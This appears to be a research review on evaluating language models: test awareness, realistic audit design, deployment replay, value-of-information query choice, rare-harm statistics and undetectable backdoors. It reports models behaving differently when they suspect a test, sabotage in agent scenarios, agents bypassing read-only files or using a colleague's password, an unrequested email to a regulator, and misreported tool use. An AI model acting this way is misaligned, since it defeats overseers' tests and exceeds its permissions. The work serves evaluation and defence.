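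Feng and colleagues then repeated the experiment while preserving the neurons' contribution to a direction in the activations that controls refusal. This restored about half of the lost refusals, although the model's stated awareness of testing remained suppressed. The loss of those statements explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, and the uncertainty interval included zero. The remaining 39% to 47% came from unstated awareness or other internal changes, which the experiment could not separate. An evaluator who steers a model away from awareness and sees more misbehaviour shouldn't assume that recognition of the test had been hiding all of it.

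Other studies find little or no effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added statements of test awareness to the reasoning of open models or removed them, and that the answers changed little, if at all. Across 30 questions on self-interest, Kaplan found essentially no correlation between how much a question resembled a test and how far harmful training shifted the answers to it. In another of Kaplan's experiments, a model read 100 harmful examples and then, on 75% of questions, mentioned being tested, but its behaviour did not detectably change.

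Neither result rules out a large effect of recognition. All of Kaplan's questions looked like tests, with an average rating of about 6 out of 7, so the comparison included few that could pass for ordinary use. Editing a model's stated reasoning may also leave its recognition intact. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a particular coding style more often in tests, then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. One model still used the style 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the gaps show that recognition can affect behaviour without a detectable mention in the reasoning, but not how often this happens.

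Small effects in ordinary models are also weak evidence against the conditional hypothesis. They justify giving it a lower prior before testing starts, but if the target is an exception, clean answers on recognisable tests will do little to reveal that. The experiments on open models also used fairly small models, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites evidence that awareness grows with model size.

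A single variable for recognition may also be too simple. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that treats a request as a test of ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of safety. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as an ability test. The requests that prompted each kind of reasoning may have differed in other ways, so the belief may not explain the whole gap. Still, a response model with three states (no recognition, recognition as an ability test and recognition as a safety test) would fit this result better than one with two.

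### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

An evaluator can't rely on the target's reasoning to reveal when it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%, but spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who tracked only the spontaneous mentions would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer. However, the question itself may prompt the recognition, so an evaluator can't tell from the later answers what the model recognised during the task.

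Internal signals don't closely match stated awareness either. Heidari and colleagues found a direction in the activations of each of six open models that partly separated test prompts from real conversations. But a prompt's position along that direction had a correlation below 0.19 with the model's statements about being tested.

To study unstated recognition directly, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, which is a model trained to have a property that researchers want to examine. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most discussion of tests and of the sign from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. Researchers can therefore use the sign as a label for whether the model recognized a test on each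 prompt.

When the system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, the academic benchmark. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the figure was only 5%, but it rose to 94% when the prompt also said that the model was being evaluated. If the prompt said that it was not being evaluated, the model used the sign less than 1% of the time on every benchmark in the comparison. Without either statement, the model responded mainly to the format of exam questions and seldom to the kind of request found in safety tests.

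Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether tools that read activations could predict the sign before it appeared. The best versions of three kinds of tool had median scores of 0.63, 0.66 and 0.72 across four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Performance varied by benchmark, and none was reliable on all four. This shows that an evaluator can't yet rely on such tools to tell which of a model's clean answers came from recognising the test. The experiment did not test whether unstated recognition makes a model behave more safely, because the researchers had trained this model only to add a sign.

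Heidari and colleagues report that this uncertainty led an outside evaluator to decline to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment, because the model so often said it was being tested. An evaluator who does give a verdict can calculate it for several recognition rates, as in the first table, and report how much the verdict depends on the rate.

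## Building queries the model does not recognise as a test

Before disguising a test, an evaluator needs to know how easily the target model recognises it. Estimates vary widely because some methods count only the suspicions a model voices, while others measure whether it can recognise a test when asked.

### Measuring recognition

The easiest method is to have a second model scan the target's answers and reasoning for any mention of a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this for the UK AI Security Institute, using simulated scenarios in which the target works as a research assistant at an AI company and could sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't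 see its reasoning.

A model that mentions it may be in a test doesn't always believe that it is. Models often raised the idea and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Suspicion is also harder to count when an auditing agent runs the conversation, because the agent may rewind when the target voices suspicion. An evaluator who scans only the final branch will then miss it, so Souly and colleagues also reported how often suspicion appeared in any branch and on average across branches.

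A scan gives a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, and scans may miss more cases in newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always voice its awareness of being tested, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

An evaluator can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* does this with 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. A judge model answers up to five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The benchmark reports the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12 judge models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each closed-source family, the newest model scored highest, so later models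 probably do better.

Comparing ranks partly corrects for the hint that the question itself gives. A question about evaluations may make the judge suspicious of everything, but if it raises every score equally, the order stays the same. Other choices can still distort the result:

- **The wording of the question.** On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 identified at most 5% of transcripts as tests when the question was about the motive behind the interaction, and over 89% of the same transcripts when it was about their origin. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08.
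- **The model that wrote the real transcripts.** This explained 11% of the variance in the scores. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Evaluators should therefore compare their tests with real conversations from the judge's own model family.

If the model answers honestly, asking it directly whether a query is a test gives something like an upper bound on how often it recognises tests, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This bound can be far higher than the rate of awareness visible in the model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of reward-hacking tests, its reasoning revealed awareness of an evaluation in 1.2% of them, but in separate calls the same model classified all of them as tests.

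Evaluators with access to a model's activations can look there for signs that it recognises a test, without asking it. Heidari and colleagues found such a signal in open models, and it scored above 0.7 in each one. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the models use it.

A third measure is the realism win rate from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026). A judge reads one audit transcript and one real transcript and tries to pick out the audit. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the wrong one. It varied more smoothly than the judge's ratings of single transcripts, which clustered around a few values. When rating single transcripts, the judge also sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

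A win rate of 50% means the judge can't tell the test transcripts from the real ones, but only if both involve similar situations. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with one another, the ones containing harmful requests usually lost to the harmless ones. It therefore helps to run some real transcripts through the same comparison and see what score they get.

### What gives a test away

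A model may recognise a test from its environment, such as a tool that returns implausible results, or from the task itself. To separate these two causes, Souly and colleagues collected real sessions their institute had run with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and summarised the task in each. They then had an improved version of Petri simulate sessions with the same tasks. When given a real session and a simulated one, the best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance.

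Although the simulated environment was convincing, the same models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, often because the tasks had such high stakes.

Realistic tests seem harder to build for more recent models. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, no single technique for improving realism reached a win rate of 20%. Differences between the simulators may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

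### Making a simulation more realistic

One remedy is to remove the clues that a query is a test. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting, and revised the scenarios by hand. These changes reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47%, but several targets also took less initiative. The revised scenarios introduced temptations later and surrounded them with mundane detail. Some targets missed the temptations, so a clean transcript from one of those runs doesn't show how the model handles temptation.

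Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from. In audits that tempted a coding agent to cheat on an impossible test, this raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used a method called critique refinement, in which a separate instance of the target model criticises each message the auditor drafts and explains how to make it more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and the target then picks the most convincing version. With four drafts and two rounds of revision per message, the win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

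This realism has three costs:

- **Computing time.** A similar budget would pay for audits of 235 turns instead of 30. The worst branches of those long audits contained more misbehaviour than the refined audits did, but were less realistic.
- **Drift from the intended test.** The refined audits followed their scenarios less closely, especially with GPT-5.5, which kept the purpose of the test in view in only 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.
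- **Possible collusion.** A target that wanted to pass could steer the auditor towards harmless tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but didn't investigate it.

Dish, the Petri add-on that runs the target inside its real surrounding software, raised the win rate on coding scenarios from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining Dish with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target.

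### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator with access to real conversations doesn't have to imitate them. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of these answers to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
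4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real traffic and check the forecast.

They tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional test. In most of the real conversations it misjudged, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

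The simulation predicted large changes well. In 13 cases, the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI's usual method, which reuses prompts that have caused misbehaviour before, also produced a forecast. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the usual method in 7. Across all the categories of behaviour, including those that the usual method doesn't cover, the simulation was correct for 84% of changes this large.

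But nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much. When smaller changes count too, the simulation scores 20 out of 27 and the usual method 16 out of 27. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that no rate would change, though their error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 15 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be 10 or about 22.

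The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any mismatch with real traffic had to come from the replay software. This mismatch was the main source of the error. They suspect the software generated answers differently from ChatGPT, and have since fixed that. Without such mismatches, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

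Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model invent the tools' responses. A judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time, which rose to 49.5% when the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

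Most outside evaluators don't have private logs, but they can replay public ones. With conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying another developer's conversations may also leave traces of the original model. In *EvalDetectBench*, judges found conversations started by Claude more lifelike than ones started by GPT or Gemini models, even after a new model had rewritten the last nine messages.

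Replay is also less informative, because the evaluator no longer designs the queries. If 2% of the people who submit essays claim expertise, the evaluator has to replay about 5,000 essays to get 100 from professed experts. Searching the logs for those conversations keeps the queries realistic, but the results then apply only to that group. Very rare behaviours are unlikely to appear in the replay.

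### Continuing real agent sessions

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) combine a real opening with a designed test. They take a public recording of someone working with a coding agent and have a language model pick a natural point to cut it. An auditor then plays the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges, steering towards a situation the evaluator has chosen. A judge scores only what the target does after the cut.

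They ran 900 audits, from 100 sessions, three situations and three target models. The judge compared 90 of the audits with other real sessions, and the audits had a realism win rate of 0.42. The real sessions that the audits continued scored 0.43, and audits that the auditor built from scratch scored 0.29. No target said outright in any of the 900 audits that it was in a test, though in five the target seemed unsure. These results are encouraging, but the 90 audits came from only 10 sessions, and a stronger judge than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they used, might notice more.

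The method lets an evaluator run controlled comparisons in a realistic setting. In one situation, the target needs to edit a file that turns out to be read-only. The three models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions, but they may have treated the file's permissions as a mistake. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test from the same 100 cuts, adding a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions.

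The drawback is that the chosen situation doesn't always arise. In another scenario, the target's password fails and a colleague's is stored in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's password in 1% to 6% of sessions, but in some sessions they never came across it. Suppose a model saw the password in only 20 of 100 sessions and used it in 3. It used the password in 3% of all sessions, but in 15% of the sessions where it had the opportunity. Evaluators should record whether the opportunity arose as well as whether the target took it.

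### Why misbehaviour can fall as realism rises

Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar adapted Petri into Gram (May 2026), a framework for detecting sabotage by agents running on Google's Gemini models. The models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of simulated runs, and in up to 8% when the auditor was trying to provoke them. Ahlqvist and colleagues note that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave brought the rate close to zero. If the models had been hiding their misbehaviour from the evaluator, greater realism should have raised the rate.

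One explanation is that the simulations caused the misbehaviour. Gemini often seemed to be playing a role, and it sometimes recognised the test and misbehaved because it thought it was supposed to show skill at deception. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. On this view, the rate near zero is the better guide to ordinary use.

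But a model that sabotages its task because of one dramatic sentence arguably has a fault, since real users will sometimes write such sentences. The model may also have had fewer chances to misbehave in the more realistic runs, as happened with Petri 2.0.

Results from critique refinement show how hard these explanations are to separate. More realistic audits raised the scores for concerning behaviour for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lowered them for GPT-5.5. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had no human to contact. The realistic audits never combined these conditions. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often when they were part of routine work.

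Making a test more realistic changes the situation as well as the chance that the target recognises it as a test, and either could change the rate of misbehaviour. To find out which did, the evaluator can restore the elements removed for realism one at a time and check that each version still gives the target an opportunity to misbehave.

### Including recognition in the score

An evaluator can allow for recognition when choosing queries by discounting each query's expected information:

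discounted score(x) = (1 − r(x)) · EIG(x),

where r(x) is the chance that the target recognises query x as a test, and EIG(x) is the expected information gain if it doesn't. The formula assumes that the evaluator learns nothing from a target that has recognised the test.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a coding agent is equally likely to be careful or opportunistic. A careful agent misuses a colleague's password 2% of the time in any situation. An opportunistic agent also misuses it 2% of the time when it recognises a test, but more often when it doesn't. The evaluator can either invent a scenario with the password in plain view or continue a real session in which the agent may never find it.

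| | Invented scenario | Continued session |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by an opportunistic agent that suspects nothing | 60% | 15% |
| Chance of recognition | 90% | 10% |
| Expected information, ignoring recognition | 0.337 bits | 0.044 bits |
| Discounted score | 0.034 bits | 0.040 bits |
| Expected information, including recognition | 0.014 bits | 0.038 bits |

Without the discount, the invented scenario looks nearly eight times as informative. With it, the continued session comes out slightly ahead.

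The last row uses the full response model from the previous section, and its values are lower than the discounted scores. The discounted score is the information the evaluator would get if they also knew which answers came from an agent that had recognised the test. They usually don't know this, so they learn less from a clean answer, and the discounted score is too high for recognisable queries. If the chance of recognising the invented scenario were 80%, its discounted score would be 0.067 bits, well above the continued session's, but the two would score about the same under the full calculation. The discount is good enough for rejecting poor queries quickly, but the full calculation is better when the scores are close.

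Estimating r is the hard part. The evaluator can calculate the score twice, once with the rate at which the model states suspicion and once with the rate at which it identifies the test when asked. For the reward-hacking tests above, these rates were 1.2% and 100%, so the discounted score could be almost the full value or zero. For replayed conversations, they were 0.007% and 5.1%, so the discount hardly changes the score.

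Souly and colleagues point out that even when a model suspects a test, its behaviour still represents its behaviour in real use if the same task would make it suspicious there too. GPT-5.2 mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, so a similar rate in a simulation is no reason to discount the results.

Evaluators also shouldn't select queries by discarding every one that makes the target say it suspects a test. The remaining queries will include those that the target recognised as tests without saying so, and the measured rate of recognition will be lower than the true rate.

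### Situations that ordinary use does not contain

Real system prompts and tools do little to make a query seem realistic if the event it describes is extraordinary. Kissane and colleagues tested a scenario in which an AI agent learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. The realism win rate was near 0% even with real system prompts and tools. Making the scenario more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real system prompts and tools to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

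Williams and colleagues note that replay can also find only the failures that the sampled conversations bring out. Past conversations may not contain a situation that triggers a failure, particularly if the new model has tools that the old one lacked. Continuation audits can add a temptation to a real session, but a session about fixing a website can't plausibly turn into a chance to take over a company's computers within three exchanges.

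The argument that a model would be equally suspicious in real use is also weaker here. Evaluators can check how suspicious a model is of harmful requests that people already make, but they have no records of real cases in which an AI agent could secretly weaken its successor's safety training. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in their scenarios, but they caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught. Their tests could have missed such a model, because the models they tested could tell the sabotage scenarios from real work when asked.

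## Weighing queries by the harm at stake when behaviours are rare

Expected information gain can mislead an evaluator even when the target model does not detect that it is being tested. The measure reflects how much an answer should change the evaluator's beliefs, but not how much those beliefs matter, so an evaluator who ranks queries by it will neglect behaviours that are very rare and very harmful.

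### How little one answer reveals about a rare behaviour

Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the target model never deletes a user's files without permission or that it does so once in 10,000 ordinary sessions. Running one ordinary session yields 0.00005 bits of expected information. Asking whether the model prefers a formal or a casual tone yields 0.531 bits, about ten thousand times as much, if both preferences are equally likely and the model's answer is correct 90% of the time.

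The session scores so low because it will almost certainly be clean, and a clean session lowers the probability of the harmful hypothesis only from 50% to 49.9975%. A deletion would confirm the hypothesis, but the evaluator has a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing one. If people use the model a billion times a day, however, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100,000 deletions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly argues that, because answers are random, a model that looks safe may give harmful answers too rarely for a test to catch them but often enough for them to occur at the scale of real use.

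The rule of three shows how many clean answers the evaluator needs. If n independent queries produce no example of a behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. The exact limit is the rate p at which n clean answers in a row would have a 5% chance, so

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. The 3 in the shortcut comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Bounding a rate at 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean answers, which cost $300 at one cent each, or $60,000 if each requires a two-dollar simulated task. This shows only that there will be at most about 100,000 deletions a day. Showing that there will be at most one a day would take about three billion clean answers.

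The limit is a ceiling, not an estimate. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some of them look more common than they are. If nobody in a trial of 300 people has a stroke, the limit is 1%, even if the drug never causes strokes.

More common behaviours can be tested with a manageable number of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5% if the harmful behaviour occurs at a rate of 1%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that. But the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the behaviour's rate, and a test of 520 prompts would miss a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 95% of the time.

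The rule also requires independent queries from the reference distribution. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' own reports and found that the counts were often of something other than independent queries. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and one Anthropic result counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Such counts can't go straight into the formula. A "0%" reported without a count is even less useful, since two failures in 500 also round to 0%.

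Automated red-teaming needs fewer queries but doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off, and the methods in the next section try to avoid it. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model may not need an exact rate, but they do need queries whose answers could change the decision.

### The value of information

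The value of information is the expected loss that a query saves by improving the decision that follows it. Write a for an action, such as releasing or withholding the model, and L(a, h) for the loss from that action if hypothesis h is true. Then

VOI(x) = min_a Σ_h P(h) · L(a, h) − Σ_y P(y | x) · min_a Σ_h P(h | y, x) · L(a, h).

The term before the minus sign is the expected loss from the best decision the evaluator could make now. The term after it is the loss they should expect if they see the answer before deciding. Expected information gain has the same structure, with entropy in place of loss. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (Huang, Acerbi and colleagues, 2024) states the same rule as a gain in utility.

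In a worked example, releasing a model that deletes files does 1,000 units of harm, withholding a clean one does 10, and correct decisions do none. The evaluator starts with a prior probability of 0.5% that the model has the behaviour. They can run a stress scenario in which the model has to finish an urgent job on a full disk. A model with the behaviour deletes files in this scenario 30% of the time. A clean model appears to do so 0.1% of the time, because of an accident or a judge's error.

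| | Chance of this result | Probability of the behaviour | Expected loss if released | Expected loss if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario | | 0.5% | 5.00 | 9.95 |
| Files deleted | 0.25% | 60.1% | 601 | 3.99 |
| No files deleted | 99.75% | 0.35% | 3.51 | 9.96 |

Without the scenario, the evaluator should release the model and accept an expected loss of 5 units. With it, they should withhold the model if it deletes files and release it otherwise, which lowers the expected loss to 3.51. The scenario therefore reduces the expected loss by 1.49 units, although it yields only 0.0094 bits of information. The tone question yields 56 times as much information but doesn't reduce the expected loss, because the evaluator would release the model whatever its tone.

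The same calculation shows why it is useful to provoke a rare behaviour. If a model with the behaviour deletes files in one ordinary session out of 10,000, an ordinary session saves 0.0005 units. The evaluator would have to run about 3,500 such sessions to save as much as one stress scenario.

The evaluator can also use it to decide when to stop. If runs of the scenario are independent, a second run after a clean first one saves 1.04 units, and each further clean run makes the next one less valuable. With 0.1 units deducted for each run, the evaluator should stop after eight clean runs. Repeating the scenario is worth much less if the runs are not independent, for instance because some detail in it always prevents the deletion.

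Choosing one query at a time can go wrong here too. With these losses, the evaluator should withhold the model once the probability of the behaviour exceeds 0.99%, about twice the prior. Consider a question that draws a suspicious answer from 60% of models with the behaviour and 40% of clean ones. One suspicious answer multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which can't change the decision, so the question has no value on its own and a greedy rule would never ask it. But two suspicious answers multiply the odds by 2.25, which is enough to change the decision, and asking two such questions reduces the expected loss by 0.21 units. Huang, Acerbi and colleagues address this problem by training a neural network to choose queries by how good the final decision will be.

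### Choosing the losses and the prior

The figures in the example are invented, and real ones are hard to defend. Only the ratio of the losses affects the decision. A ratio of 1,000 to 10 means the evaluator would withhold 100 clean models to avoid releasing one that deletes files. People may find it easier to say how many clean models they would withhold than to put a dollar cost on a deletion.

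Severity classes are a common substitute for numbers. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) sorted 24 test scenarios by the harm a wrong answer would do, rating nine as catastrophic, 14 as high and one as medium. A second rater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, confirmed all nine catastrophic ratings and was never more than one level away on the others. This is some evidence that raters can agree on an order. But the catastrophic class included both injuries to workers and six-figure financial losses, and the classes don't show how many "high" cases are as bad as one catastrophe.

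Priors are no easier to estimate. An evaluator could count how many earlier models had the behaviour, but the rule of three applies to models as well as to answers. If none of 30 comparable models had it, the upper limit on the prior is still about 10%. Supporting a limit of 0.5% would take a record of 600 models without the behaviour, which no developer has. A prior that low has to rest partly on judgment about how the developer trained the model.

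A developer could choose these numbers to get the answer it wants. The table shows the value of the stress scenario under different assumptions, with the loss from withholding a clean model fixed at 10 units.

| Prior | Loss from releasing a model with the behaviour | Best decision without the scenario | Value of one scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,000 | Release | 0.14 |
| 0.5% | 100 | Release | 0.14 |
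| 0.5% | 1,000 | Release | 1.49 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | Withhold | 0 |
| 2% | 1,000 | Withhold | 0 |

Someone who wants to skip the test can get a low value for it by assuming little danger. Assuming great danger also makes a single run worthless, because one clean result would not be reassuring enough to justify release, although with a prior of 2%, three clean runs in a row would be. The tone question is worth nothing in every row, so uncertainty about the numbers affects how much testing to do more than which of these two queries to choose.

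The best protection against convenient numbers is to write them down before testing, publish them with the results, and report the range over which the decision stays the same. Critics can then substitute their own numbers. Going back to measuring information in bits doesn't avoid the problem. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) points out that anyone who picks a measure of uncertainty has implicitly picked the kinds of decision for which it is the right measure. Entropy suits decisions in which a mistake about tone is as bad as an equally confident mistake about deleted files.

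Iqbal and Rainforth focus mainly on a different problem, that the person who designs the tests often doesn't make the decision. An outside evaluator reports to a developer or a regulator, who may follow a fixed rule. Under such a rule, more information can do harm. If a developer withholds any model that fails even one stress scenario, ten scenarios reduce the expected loss in the worked example from 5 units to 0.24. But with 1,000 scenarios, a clean model has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and the expected loss rises to 6.3 units, more than with no testing.

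More information can't increase the expected loss if the decision-maker always takes the best action given the evidence, but it can if they follow some other rule. Iqbal and Rainforth therefore score each plan for collecting data by the loss that would result from the decision rule actually in use. An evaluator who doesn't know the rule can average over the plausible ones or choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss.

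### Information about trivia

Comparisons between two models provide a measured example of a search that found large differences of little importance. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by looking for the places where they disagreed most. They had one version answer real users' prompts from WildChat, then fed the answers to both versions and scored every token:

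score = KL / (H₁ + H₂).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differ. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of those probabilities, and dividing by them lowers the score where both versions are unsure. At the highest-scoring points, the researchers drew 20 short continuations from each version and asked a language model to describe the differences.

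Most of the differences were in formatting. At one point, all 20 continuations from one version opened a formula with two dollar signs, and all 20 from the other used one. At another, one version wrote headings and the other wrote bold text. An evaluator trying to tell the versions apart would get almost a full bit of information from either difference, but would learn nothing about whether either version was safe.

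These two versions may not have differed in anything more serious, since two other methods also found mostly differences in format and style. A second comparison, between Qwen-2.5-7B and a copy trained on risky financial advice, is more informative because the researchers knew the copy was harmful. They used 500 new prompts to check what the methods had found.

| Finding about the retrained copy | Share of prompts where it applied | How often it picked out the right model |
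|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |

Earlier work combined these two measures into a single score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Harmful advice scores 0.034 and short answers score 0.73. To rank harmful advice first, an evaluator would have to weight it more than 21 times as heavily as brevity, which most people would readily do. Kempf and colleagues report frequency and accuracy separately so that a combined score doesn't hide rare but reliable differences.

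They also had three language models rate how valuable each finding would be to a practitioner, from 1 to 5. The blunt statement about harmful advice averaged 2.67. A longer version, which described the advice as potentially harmful and presented with too much confidence, averaged 4.33. Language models can help sort a long list of findings, but an evaluator shouldn't take loss figures from them without checking whether a rewording changes the answer.

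In *PromptSplit*, Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026) also looked for the kinds of prompts on which two models differ. Two of the top differences between Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 were in answers to trivia. When asked who played various television and film characters, Qwen kept naming Morgan Freeman. This is weaker evidence that such methods favour trivia, because the prompts came from a set of factual questions.

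Methods that compare the models' internal activations have found more meaningful differences. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a program to describe two models' activations with one set of features, some of which it could use for only one of the models. It assigned Qwen3-8B a feature that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama 3.1 8B one for American exceptionalism. In a simulation, the method found more of the true differences than a standard version did, but it also raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit because missing a difference is worse than checking a false one, though they don't quantify either loss. The method requires the models' weights, so an evaluator who can only send queries can't use it.

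Weighing findings by harm doesn't help if the behaviour never appears. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, and none of the differences they found involved this assumption. The model made the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even on those, it made the assumption no more often than the original model. An evaluator who suspected the behaviour could write better prompts, but that may be impossible if someone has deliberately hidden a trigger.

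### Triggers that no query can find

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Even a simple trigger can be too hard to find by sending queries. A password of eight random lowercase letters has about 209 billion possibilities, so a model with that trigger could behave perfectly on every query an evaluator has time to send.

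Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a much stronger result. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor as follows:

1. It generates a pair of keys for a digital signature scheme. The secret key creates signatures, and the public key checks them.
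2. It treats every loan application as a message followed by a possible signature, which could sit in minor details such as the last digits of the amount requested.
3. It adds a signature check that runs alongside the ordinary classifier. If the signature is valid for the message, the check takes over and gives whatever output the company wants.

Anyone with the secret key can then alter an application slightly and have it approved. Without the key, no one can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing many valid ones. If one possible signature in 2^128 were valid, a tester who tried a billion a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. The proof also rules out cleverer strategies, because any efficient method of finding an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original could be used to forge signatures.

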